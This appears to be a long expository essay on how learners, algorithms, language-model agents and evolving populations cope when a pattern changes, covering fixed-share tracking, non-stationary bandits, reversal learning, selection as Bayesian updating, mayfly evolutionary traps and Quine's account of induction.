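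Bakshi's second problem is Goodman's puzzle applied to methods. For any inductive method, we can describe another that has made the same predictions up to now but will differ in the next round, and others that will first differ two or three rounds from now. All have the same record and so the same weight. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction doesn't justify induction even for now, whereas Sterkenburg allowed that it does.

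Schurz would keep such methods out of the pool because they are needlessly complex, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Bakshi objects that leaving them out amounts to assuming that none of them predicts the true sequence perfectly, which is the sort of inductive assumption meta-induction was supposed to avoid. The objection seems right if the aim is to answer Hume, but it doesn't affect the limit on regret, which holds whichever methods are in the pool.

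The choice of pool can nevertheless determine the prediction, much as a prior does. Suppose a thousand As have appeared and the pool contains the straight rule and one rival that has always agreed with it but will predict B from now on. Their weights are equal, so the learner gives A a probability of one half. With ten such rivals, the probability falls to 1/11. If As keep appearing, the learner will need to see 17 more before it again considers A more likely than B.

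## How fast can a learner recover once the pattern has changed?

A meta-inductivist can recover from a pattern change as slowly as a learner using Laplace's rule, even though its regret stays low. Suppose the environment shows A for 500 rounds and then B for 500, and the pool contains only "always A" and "always B". If the learning rate η is fixed at 1, each point of lead multiplies a method's relative weight by e, or about 2.7. After 500 As, "always A" leads by 500 points. Each B reduces that lead by one point, so the learner considers A more likely than B in every round of the second half.

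The learner scores about 499.5 points, nearly all of them in the first half. Each constant method scores 500, so the learner's regret is about half a point. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) describes a similar case, in which an algorithm has zero regret even though it loses one point more than it had to in every round of the second half.

Tracking regret allows the competitor a limited number of switches between methods:

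tracking regret = score of the best sequence of methods with at most k switches − learner's score

Switching from "always A" to "always B" after round 500 gives a perfect score of 1,000, so the learner's tracking regret for k = 1 is about 500 points. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) notes that ordinary regret is the special case with no switches. Without a limit on switches, the competitor would be right in every round of every possible game, and no learner can come close to that on all sequences.

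### Giving weight back

A learner can keep tracking regret low by treating every sequence of methods as a single method. With two methods, a thousand rounds and at most one switch, there are only 2,000 sequences. With exactly ten switches, there are more than 10^23, far too many to keep a separate weight for each.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a way to do nearly as well with a single weight per method. Their fixed-share algorithm first updates the weights by past success in the usual way. Each method then gives a small fraction α (alpha) of its weight to the others. With two methods, this makes

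new weight of "always B" = α + (1 − 2α) × its updated weight

A method that has failed for a long time therefore always keeps some weight, much as mutation can restore a variant that a population has lost. With a share of 1 percent, the weight of "always B" settles at about 1.6 percent during the first 500 rounds. Once the Bs begin, that weight more than doubles in each of the next three rounds.

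| Round | Probability of B with a 1% share | Probability of B without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 501 (first B) | 1.6% | below 10^−200 |
| 502 | 5% | below 10^−200 |
| 503 | 13% | below 10^−200 |
| 504 | 30% | below 10^−200 |
| 505 | 54% | below 10^−200 |
| 508 | 95% | below 10^−200 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 27% |

The learner favours the wrong state four times and then recovers, whereas without sharing it would have needed 500 rounds. With sharing, it scores about 979 points over the whole game, so its tracking regret is about 21. Because the lost weight grows back exponentially, even a share a hundred times smaller would delay recovery only to about the tenth round.

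### What readiness costs

Sharing increases the learner's losses when nothing changes. In a run of a thousand As, the learner with a 1 percent share loses about 17 points, because it keeps putting a little weight on B. Without sharing, it would lose about one. Sharing also makes the learner easier to mislead. If A has a steady 80 percent chance, a run of four Bs has a 1 in 625 chance of starting in any given round, and every such run makes this learner favour B.

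Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, worked out the worst case exactly for a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose there are N methods and T rounds, and the best sequence consists of m segments, with a different method in each. Adding up the worst case for each segment gives Herbster and Warmuth's limit on tracking regret:

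ln N + (m − 1) × ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − m) × ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term comes from not knowing which method to start with. The second comes from the changes. In the worst case, the newly best method has only the weight that the others have just shared with it. With two methods and a 1 percent share, that weight is 1 percent, so each change adds up to −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The third term comes from keeping some weight on the other method in case the pattern changes again. In each remaining round, the learner can put at most 99 percent of the weight on the right method, which adds about 0.01.

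For one change in a thousand rounds, the total is 15.3. A share of about 0.1 percent would lower it to 8.6, and is the best choice because the environment changes at about one in a thousand opportunities. But choosing the best share requires knowing how often the environment will change, and the record can't guarantee that either. The share is in effect part of the learner's prior. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a share of 0 turns the algorithm into an ordinary Bayesian mixture. A share of 1 gives a fixed average of the methods, which no evidence can alter.

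A learner can avoid guessing the rate of change by reducing its share as the game goes on. Adamskiy and colleagues show that with two methods and a share of 1/(2t) in round t, the learner's regret over any stretch of rounds ending in round t is at most ln 2 + ln t. For stretches ending in round 1,000, that limit is 7.6, whether they began in round 1 or 501. They also prove that no other algorithm can beat fixed share by this standard, since each does at least as badly in the worst case as some version of fixed share. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) gives a general way to turn many ordinary low-regret learners into ones that do nearly as well as possible on every stretch. As with meta-induction, all these guarantees cover only the methods in the pool.

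### How much of the past to keep

Another remedy is to ignore old observations. An agent with a sliding window counts only the last few rounds and chooses the state that appeared more often in them. Suppose one of two states has an 80 percent chance of appearing in each round, and the states occasionally swap chances.

| Length of window | Accuracy when nothing changes | New rounds needed to outnumber the old ones after a swap |
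|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 68% | 1 |
| 5 rounds | 76.5% | 3 |
| 25 rounds | 80% | 13 |

A learner using the longest window comes very close to the best possible 80 percent but is the slowest to recover. With the shortest window, the learner just copies the last state, so it recovers at once but often mistakes noise for change. Estimates from a few observations are noisy, while estimates from many may be out of date. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this as a tension between remembering and forgetting.

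### Options the agent has abandoned

In the two-option game, an agent that chooses A still finds out whether B would have been right. In many real choices, people don't learn what the other option would have given them. A customer who has stopped going to a bakery doesn't find out whether its new pastry chef makes better croissants. Researchers study this problem with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of K options and sees only that option's payoff. Regret in this setting usually means the loss compared with picking the best option in every round.

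An agent that stops trying an option will never learn that the option has improved. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) starts with an agent that tries each option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the best one. If the payoffs change just after it commits, it keeps choosing the wrong option forever.

Occasional experiments do not guarantee a quick recovery. Mendelson and Tadmor consider an agent that picks an option at random in a fixed fraction of rounds and otherwise picks the one with the best average payoff so far. One option always pays half a point. Another pays nothing for roughly the first half of the game and a full point after that. The second option's average stays below half a point until the agent has collected as many full points from it as zeros. An agent that experiments more often collects the full points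 faster, but it has also collected more zeros before the change. Whatever its rate of experimentation, the agent loses at least T/8 points over T rounds. Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect belief inertia.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that doing very well in a stable environment makes an agent vulnerable to change. If an agent's expected regret over T rounds is R when one option stays best throughout, its regret is at least of the order of T/R in a similar game where a neglected option becomes the best for a while. An agent with a small R has rarely tried the inferior options. If it tries one of them ten times in 10,000 rounds, the gaps between trials average about a thousand rounds, so the option can improve and worsen again without the agent noticing. No agent can keep both regrets below the order of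 √T. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for payoffs without randomness when one option improves once.

In one of Garivier and Moulines's simulations, an option's chance of paying off jumped from 40 to 90 percent in round 3,000 and fell back in round 5,000. The standard UCB algorithm, which favours options with high average payoffs but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried, detected the improvement quickly because it still had little data on that option. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the option that was now best. Versions of UCB that discounted or discarded old payoffs recovered much faster.

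Besbes and colleagues established how well any agent can do when payoffs may change gradually as well as suddenly. They measure the total change V by taking the largest change in any option's expected payoff from each round to the next and adding these up over the game. For some positive constant C, every agent's worst-case regret is at least

C × (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

In a stable environment, good algorithms keep it to the order of √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

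The proof divides the game's T rounds into blocks of Δ rounds. In each block, one option gives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2. A new random draw picks the better option at the start of every block, so nothing the agent learned in earlier blocks helps. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the block ends before the agent can reliably find the better option. The agent then loses about Δ × ε, or √Δ, per block, which adds up to T/√Δ over the whole game. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss, but every new draw can use up some of the allowed change, V. For a fixed number of options, the shortest blocks that V allows last about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, which gives a total loss of about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

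A simple policy nearly achieves this limit by running a standard algorithm and restarting it on a fixed schedule, discarding everything it has learned. With two options, a million rounds and V equal to 1, it restarts about every 11,000 rounds. No policy can do better in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of options. The agent must know V in advance to set the schedule. If V grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no policy can make the average loss per round shrink towards zero.

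Sliding windows are a worse remedy than their popularity suggests. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that even if the payoffs change at most once, the worst-case regret of the standard sliding-window version of UCB grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) for every window length. If the window is short, the agent keeps forgetting why it rejected the inferior options and has to test them again, while if it is long, the agent still relies on old payoffs after the change. EXP3.S, an adaptation of fixed share to bandits, keeps its regret close to the order of √T on the same problems.

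### Flies and people

Animals also have to notice when something they learned no longer holds. In a reversal-learning experiment, an animal learns which of two cues goes with a reward, and the experimenter then swaps them. The simplest model of learning has a constant learning rate. If the animal corrects 10 percent of its error after each outcome, half the error is gone after about seven outcomes, however large it was at first. The model therefore predicts that relearning will take as long as learning did.

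Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017) tested this with fruit flies in *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*. Groups of five could move between food that smelled of pineapple and food that smelled of grapefruit, one of which contained bitter caffeine. After the researchers switched which food contained the caffeine, the flies first went to the food that had been good before. But they reached the midpoint of their change in preference after an average of 10.7 minutes, compared with 15 minutes the first time. All six genetic strains learned faster after the switch than before it.

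The flies may have learned something about change itself, but practice in finding and tasting the two foods could also have helped. In an earlier study, Ren and colleagues punished flies with heat for turning the wrong way at a visual signal, and the flies learned more slowly after the reversal. That experiment lasted only half an hour and involved a different sense, so short-term memory may have played a larger part.

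Psychologists have mostly asked whether people learn faster in a volatile environment, one that changes often. They should, because old outcomes are a poorer guide there. Timothy Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that people used higher learning rates when the chances of reward kept changing. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports the same for players who moved at random between a volatile casino and a stable one, and a second experiment with 51 people confirmed it. But in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had higher learning rates in the stable environment, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal.

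People seem to have particular trouble telling change from noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants raised their learning rates when rewards were volatile, but did not lower them when rewards were noisy. When volatility was low, they even learned faster with more noise, although noise is a reason to react less to each outcome. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* found that volatility raised learning from good outcomes only when there was little noise. In noisy environments, people with more anxious traits learned from bad outcomes about as fast whether the environment changed seldom or often. This is consistent with mistaking a run of bad luck for a change in the rules.

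### Language-model agents

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 256 tasks, each with a hidden rule. In each task, the model chose between four actions in a series of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare. It could first invent test cases and see how well each action would do. At some point the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed.

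On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the accuracy of the six models that had been doing better than chance fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The best model overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

Just before the change and again at the end, Wang and colleagues also asked the agents which factors mattered and in which direction. The two answers were identical in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Some of these agents may have been relying on an incomplete rule from the start, since an agent that has overlooked a factor is unlikely to notice when its effect changes. The agents were also better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one now worked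 the other way. They identified the new factor but missed the reversal in 17.7 percent of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the new factor in 4.1 percent.

When Wang and colleagues required the agents to test more, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by two points. Which tests the agents ran seems to have mattered more than how many. A given model tended to identify the change better in episodes where it repeated more of its old tests. This makes sense, because a different result from the same test is direct evidence that something has changed.

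Another experiment examined how training affects an agent's willingness to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on millions of simple puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, the agent has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time. In a few games the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. If the rule has changed in a fraction ν (nu) of games, then after k failures of the key the probability that it has changed in this one is

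ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

If ν is 5 percent, this probability is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44 percent, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches.

The models had learned from games played by a simulated player who switched with these probabilities, and they copied it closely, giving the hammer a 56 percent probability after two failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made the models more decisive with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The hammer's probability rose to 77 percent after two failures and fell from 22 to 10 percent after one, when trying the key again is still the better choice.

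The result was different when the original games had seldom shown the switch. If it appeared in no more than 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it. The models rarely tried the hammer at the right moment, so training seldom rewarded it. Training continued to reward the key, which cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. This resembles the problem of the abandoned option, except that here reinforcement learning itself made the neglected choice rarer.

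Most runs learned the switch for all nine puzzle rules tested or for none. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds before training. The training method gives the model several attempts at the same puzzle and strengthens those that do better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch depended on the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. About 10 such groups gave a 1 in 10 chance, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave a 9 in 10 chance.

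These numbers apply to small models in an artificial world, and other training settings changed the threshold. A switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions had seemed impossible to learn, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

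## Can selection by survival find the true pattern?

Selection by survival can change a population's behaviour without any individual learning. Agents whose rules suit the environment live and leave copies, while the others die or leave fewer. The main difficulty of the lethal game is that an agent's first mistake kills it. Selection may seem to get around this, because a population can survive a mistake as long as some of its members avoid it.

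### Two survivors

An eleven-round plan is a list of eleven choices, such as AABABBBAABA. There are 2^11, or 2,048, such plans. Suppose 2,048 agents play the lethal game, each with a different fixed plan. Whichever state comes first, half of the plans begin with the wrong choice, so 1,024 agents die in the first round. The second round kills 512 and the third kills 256. After ten rounds, two agents remain.

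Both have perfect records. Their plans agree on the first ten rounds but aren't identical, so one must choose A in round eleven and the other B.

Two agents were certain to survive ten rounds, because two plans match the first ten states of any sequence, including one produced by coin tosses. Someone who met only one of the survivors might still credit it with insight, since any particular agent had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving by luck. The result shows that these two plans match the first ten states and the other 2,046 don't, but not that either plan has any connection with whatever produces the states. One of the two is certain to match the eleventh state as well, so its perfect record over eleven rounds will be no more impressive.

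A different starting population can make the survivors nearly unanimous. Suppose we add 2,048 agents that always choose A, and the first ten states are all A. Then 2,050 agents are alive, and 2,049 of them will choose A in round eleven. That majority is a result of how we chose the population. If the eleventh state is B, the one agent that chose B will be the only survivor out of 4,096.

Selection can find the true pattern when some agents have the true rule from the start and the rival rules soon fail. Suppose the environment repeats AAB forever, and each agent follows one of three rules: "always A", "alternate, starting with A" or "repeat AAB". The alternators die in round two and the agents that always choose A die in round three. After that, only the agents that repeat AAB remain, and none of them die.

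A fourth rule, "repeat AAB until round 999, then always choose A", would make no mistake before round 1,002, so until then its followers would do as well as those with the true rule. For selection to find the true pattern, the pattern also has to last. If the environment switches to "always A" after round 999, the agents that repeat AAB die in round 1,002, and only followers of the fourth rule survive. Nothing in the first 1,001 rounds distinguishes these two situations.

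### Selection as Bayes' rule

The two survivors split evenly over round eleven, just like the Bayesian learner that gives equal weight to every sequence. The results match because selection and Bayes' rule have the same mathematical form, as Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out.

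Suppose a population has N members and a share x_i of them belong to type i. Each member of that type leaves w_i descendants on average, which is the type's fitness. The next generation then contains N × x_i × w_i members of type i. Adding up all the types gives a total of N × w̄, where w̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Dividing the first number by the second gives the type's new share:

new x_i = x_i × w_i / w̄

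Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes' rule, p(H | E) = p(H) × p(E | H) / p(E), has the same form.

| Selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Type's share of the population | Prior weight of a pattern |
| Type's fitness | Likelihood, the probability of the evidence under that pattern |
| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Type's new share | Weight of the pattern after the evidence |

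For example, suppose one type of plant leaves eight offspring in a wet year and two in a dry year, while another does the reverse. If they start with equal shares, the first type makes up 80 percent of the population after one wet year and 94 percent after two. A Bayesian learner that began with even odds between "each year has an 80 percent chance of being wet" and "each year has a 20 percent chance of being wet" would assign the same probabilities to the first hypothesis after those years. In the lethal game, fitness is 1 for agents that choose correctly and 0 for the rest, so selection only removes the plans that are inconsistent with the record.

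The total size of the population also has a counterpart in Bayesian learning. A population is at least as large as the number of descendants of its best type. If that type began as one of m equally common types, the population is at least 1/m as large as it would be if everyone had belonged to that type from the start. The logarithm of the population's size therefore falls short by at most ln m, which is also the limit on a Bayesian learner's regret.

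*Redefining Fitness* (2025) proposes defining fitness as the likelihood of the environment's state given the type, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the state. The definition fits the two plants well, because each does best in the years it is suited to. But a plant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rival in both wet and dry years will also take over, even though it is no better matched to the weather. A type's share can therefore grow without its implicit forecast being better.

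Fitness can also depend on how common the other types are, as in the minority game, where a choice wins only if most players make the other one. But the likelihood in Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the weights of rival hypotheses, so Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses the equation to model a single agent, with the shares representing its weights on different hypotheses.

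### When every rule is wrong

Selection can only choose among the types that exist. Suppose each year has an 80 percent chance of being wet, but a plant population contains only two types. One leaves 6 offspring in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, which would match a 60 percent chance of rain. The other leaves 9.9 and 0.1, which would match a 99 percent chance. Although 99 percent is slightly closer to the true 80 percent, the first type's numbers grow on average by about 40 percent a year relative to the second's, because the second leaves so few offspring in dry years. Eventually almost every plant will belong to the first type, and a biologist who assumes the population is perfectly adapted might wrongly conclude that 60 percent of years are wet.

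Shalizi proved a general version of this result. It compares types by their long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which a type multiplies each generation. Under certain conditions, most importantly that these averages converge over time, every type with a lower long-run growth rate than the best available one shrinks towards a share of zero. This holds even if every type is wrong about the environment. Shalizi doubts that updating could work unless a hypothesis's past success at prediction is some guide to its future success. That assumption is Hume's missing premise, applied to the performance of rules rather than to the states.

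Sometimes no single type wins. In Shalizi's example, translated into As and Bs, the environment's states come from repeated tosses of a fair coin, with one B for heads and two As for tails. Runs of As between Bs therefore always have an even length. Under every available hypothesis, the chance of the next state depends on some fixed number of earlier states, and A and B are always both possible. These hypotheses are all false, because each allows a single A between two Bs, which never happens. As the record grows, the weight keeps moving to hypotheses that use more earlier states, and the weighted average of their predictions approaches the true probabilities, even though every hypothesis remains false.

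An individual agent can't use this average. It acts on its own rule, and if that rule is wrong in a lethal round, the agent dies, however well the population predicts on average.

### The loss of variation

While the pattern lasts, selection removes types that the population may need after the pattern changes. If one of two types has half the fitness of the other, the ratio of its numbers to the other's halves in every generation. If the two began in equal numbers, the fitter type outnumbers the other by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, after 20 generations.

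In the replicator equation, a type's share can become tiny but never reaches zero unless its fitness is zero. If the environment reversed after 20 generations, so that the rare type had twice the fitness of its rival, the two would have equal shares again after another 20. But a real population consists of whole individuals. In a population of 100,000, a share of one in a million is a tenth of an individual, so the type has probably disappeared, and no later advantage can bring it back.

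Mutation can bring back the unsuitable type. Suppose one offspring in a million switches type in each generation. The unsuitable type then stops declining at about two in a million of the population, however long the old conditions last. After a reversal, it needs about 19 generations to reach half the population. Without mutation, it would need a thousand generations to recover from a thousand generations of decline, even in an imaginary population large enough never to lose it. When two types switch at equal rates, selection with mutation is exactly the fixed-share algorithm for tracking the best expert, and the mutation rate is the share of its weight that each expert gives to the other.

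These figures assume a huge population. A billion bacteria would include about 2,000 of the rare type when the change came. A population of 10,000 animals would usually include none, and the right mutation would appear only about once in 100 generations. A particular mutation can be much rarer than this. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) gives typical rates for the bacterium *E. coli* of one mutation per 1,000 to 10,000 copies of the whole genome. The genome has about 4.6 million positions, so even at the higher rate, any given position changes only about once in five billion copies.

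Migration can restore a lost type faster if that type survives elsewhere. The Edith's checkerspot butterfly used to lay its eggs on a native plant, *Collinsia*, in a meadow near Carson City, Nevada. Cattle ranching then brought in a European plantain. Singer's (2011) *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom* reports that field experiments in the 1970s found strong selection for using the plantain, and that inherited differences accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in where the butterflies preferred to lay. The population came to depend entirely on the plantain. UT News' *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* reports that ranching ended in 2005 and the butterflies died out soon afterwards. Grasses that the cattle no longer ate had grown over the plantain and shaded the caterpillars, which need warmth.

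*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) reports that butterflies that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014. Migration had restored the old type eight or nine years after the change, but the population that had lived there had already died out.

Dormancy works like migration from the past, because seeds that have lain in the soil for years come from a time when the mix of types was different. Suppose a type with half its rival's fitness has been declining for ten generations, and 1 percent of this year's seedlings come from seeds buried at the start. The type was about a thousand times more common then, so the old seeds raise its share about elevenfold. This works only as long as buried seeds stay alive. A lineage can also preserve variety by producing mixed offspring in every generation.

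### Mayflies on asphalt

A change in the environment can also make an inherited rule lead to bad choices. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe animals that rely on a cue that used to indicate a good choice but no longer does, usually because people have suddenly altered the environment. They call this an evolutionary trap, and an ecological trap if the choice is about where to live. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) explain that in the most severe traps, animals can prefer the option that is worst for their survival or reproduction.

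Mayflies are a well-studied example. The adults live only briefly, and the females must lay their eggs in water. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics report seeing six species swarm, mate and lay eggs on a dry road beside a mountain stream near Budapest. A female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die if laid on asphalt.

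Kriska and colleagues suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarised light. Light from the sky vibrates in many directions, but light reflected at a low angle from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. To test their idea, they laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and varied their positions at random. At intervals during the evening, they counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table gives the total landings on three evenings for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, and the percentage of the reflected light that was polarised.

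| Surface | Polarisation | 23 May 1996 | 17 June 1996 | 11 May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 530 | 217 | 651 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | – | – | 29 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 10 | – | – |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | – | 3 | 2 |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 4 | – | 12 |

The comparisons rule out several other explanations. The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, so darkness wasn't the attraction. The white plastic was the same material and presumably smelled the same. The sheets didn't differ in temperature. The swarm followed the black plastic when Kriska and colleagues moved it slowly, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that it no longer reflected horizontally polarised light. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a similar result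 for another species, *Ephemera danica*. Smooth black plastic attracted the most mayflies, while a matt black surface textured like a rose petal, which polarises light only weakly, attracted practically none.

Mayflies recognise water by the polarised light it reflects, and Kriska and colleagues suggest that a road can attract them more strongly than water does. Ripples disturb the polarisation of light from a stream, and light coming back up through the water weakens it, whereas dry asphalt polarised about 31 percent of the light and did so evenly. The road's warmth also let the mayflies go on swarming for about 15 minutes longer in the evening.

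The mayflies' rule resembles the plans of the two survivors. Before people built roads, water was almost the only surface that reflected horizontally polarised light, with natural tar pits a rare exception. "Lay eggs on water" and "lay eggs where the light is horizontally polarised" therefore led to nearly the same behaviour, so generations of success could not favour the first rule over the second.

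The same cue can mislead one species through the behaviour of another. Hairworms grow inside praying mantises but reproduce in water, and they make their hosts approach horizontally polarised light and jump into the water. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024) found average polarisation of 38 percent on permanent water, 13 percent on water that dries up and 30 percent on asphalt. At sites in Taiwan and Japan, more than 80 percent of the mantises collected on asphalt roads carried the parasite, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those collected from trees. In a greenhouse, infected mantises also walked on asphalt more often than on cement, which polarises light less.

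These studies show that the traps kill individuals, but not that they are wiping out populations. Sawada and colleagues call the effect on hairworm numbers uncertain. According to Schlaepfer and colleagues, a trap can cause extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts. In the model from *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), extinction is more likely when people degrade an existing habitat than when they add a new one that acts as a trap. The model also suggests that rapid evolution could save many populations. Mayflies could evolve this way only if some already respond differently to asphalt, or if a mutation produces that difference in time.

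### Induction or trial and error?

If selection follows the same formula as Bayes' rule, populations might be described as reasoning inductively. Harper calls the replicator equation an inference dynamic. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) describes the initial population as encoding predictions about which characteristics suit the environment, and selection as supplying new information. On this view, when a plant population becomes drought-resistant after many dry years, the change amounts to an inference that the climate is dry.

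The philosopher Karl Popper held that science doesn't use induction at all. Scientists guess, try to refute their guesses and keep the ones that survive. Nielson and Elton (2021) argue in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* that Popper solved Hume's problem this way. They also defend Donald Campbell's broader claim that all knowledge, including whatever biological evolution produces, comes from variation and selection. A tree that sheds its leaves before winter doesn't need to expect winter. Its ancestors varied, and those that shed their leaves in time left more offspring.

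Nielson and Elton argue that it is rational to adopt a theory that has survived a test its rival failed, though they don't claim that the theory is even probable. This advice doesn't help with round eleven, because the two remaining plans disagree and both have passed every test. Even if only one theory had survived, its past success would be a reason to rely on it in the next round only if past success bears on the future. An agent can use Popper's method to find out which guesses have failed, but to act it needs to know which one to trust next.

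The dispute is also partly about what "variation and selection" means. Nielson and Elton apply the term to any process that generates possible solutions and keeps the better ones, including the training of neural networks. By this definition, a Bayesian learner also works by variation and selection, since it starts with many hypotheses and shifts weight to those that do well.

Iacovacci rejects the Bayesian interpretation for more specific reasons. The replicator equation ignores mutation and assumes an infinite population, whereas in real populations chance also changes the shares. Many processes of proportional growth follow the same equation without being inferences. Iacovacci proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment, in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring receives the treatment. The change in mean fitness from one generation to the next is then

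Var(w) / w̄ + E[w × τ] / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which increases with the variation in fitness across the population. In the second term, τ (tau) is the average effect on fitness of the mutations that arise from each type, weighted by their probabilities, and E is the average over the population.

This account gives mutation a role that the replicator equation leaves out, but Iacovacci restricts it to static environments. An experiment done this year measures a mutation's effect under this year's conditions. Using that result to predict whether the mutation will help after the climate changes would be an induction.

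Selection can also be compared with Bayesian learning when there is mutation. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that selection followed by mutation matches the predictions of a Bayesian learner who thinks the true hypothesis may change from one round to the next. The mutation rates correspond to the rates of change the learner assumes. Such learners usually forget old evidence exponentially fast, so Akyıldız thinks evolution is more like tracking a moving target than learning. But the match is only formal, because mutation rates need not be related to how often the environment actually changes.

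Mutation also gives trial and error an advantage over a learner with a fixed list of hypotheses. Mutation can produce a rule that no member of the population had before, while Bayes' rule only redistributes weight among hypotheses already on the list.

Both sides are partly right. If induction means drawing a conclusion about unobserved cases, selection is not induction, because nothing in the process has to represent the future. But the results of selection stay useful only if the environment keeps favouring what it favoured before, and induction needs the same condition. This matters for W. V. Quine's suggestion that natural selection explains why our inductions tend to succeed.

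Campbell's example of trial and error has the same limitation. When a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is blocked, it tries one direction after another and keeps to the first open one until it meets another obstacle. It doesn't need to predict anything, but if the obstacles moved at random after every stroke, keeping to the open direction would work no better than choosing a new one each time.

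## Does evolution explain why our own inductions succeed?

Mayflies inherit a rule for finding water, and people seem to inherit at least part of how they learn from experience. To extend any pattern, a learner must treat some observations as alike, and Goodman's grue example showed that the observations alone don't determine which ones. In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that natural selection had largely shaped which things we treat as alike.

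Quine's argument starts from the way children learn words. A child who has heard several red things called "red" soon applies the word to new ones, but only because red things already look alike to her. If all things seemed equally similar to her, then after a dozen red examples she would be no more likely to apply the word to another red thing than to a blue one. Some sense of similarity must therefore come before learning, and Quine asked why ours fits the world well enough that our predictions are so often right.

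Quine answered that our sense of similarity is partly inherited. Animals that grouped berries by the wrong features ate poisonous ones, and animals with better groupings left more offspring. He wrote that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing ...". In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he called our sense of similarity, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection".

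Quine offered this only as a partial explanation. Selection could act on our ancestors' predictions about food and predators, but not on predictions about radium chloride crystals, because their survival never depended on those. He added that our standards of similarity change as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces them with its own. Colour, for example, matters a lot when we look for fruit but very little in physics. People reached the scientific standards by testing predictions and revising theories, so evolution explains at most how they could begin.

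### What past survival can explain

If Quine is right, we know why people's inductions have mostly succeeded so far, but it doesn't follow that we can trust the next one.

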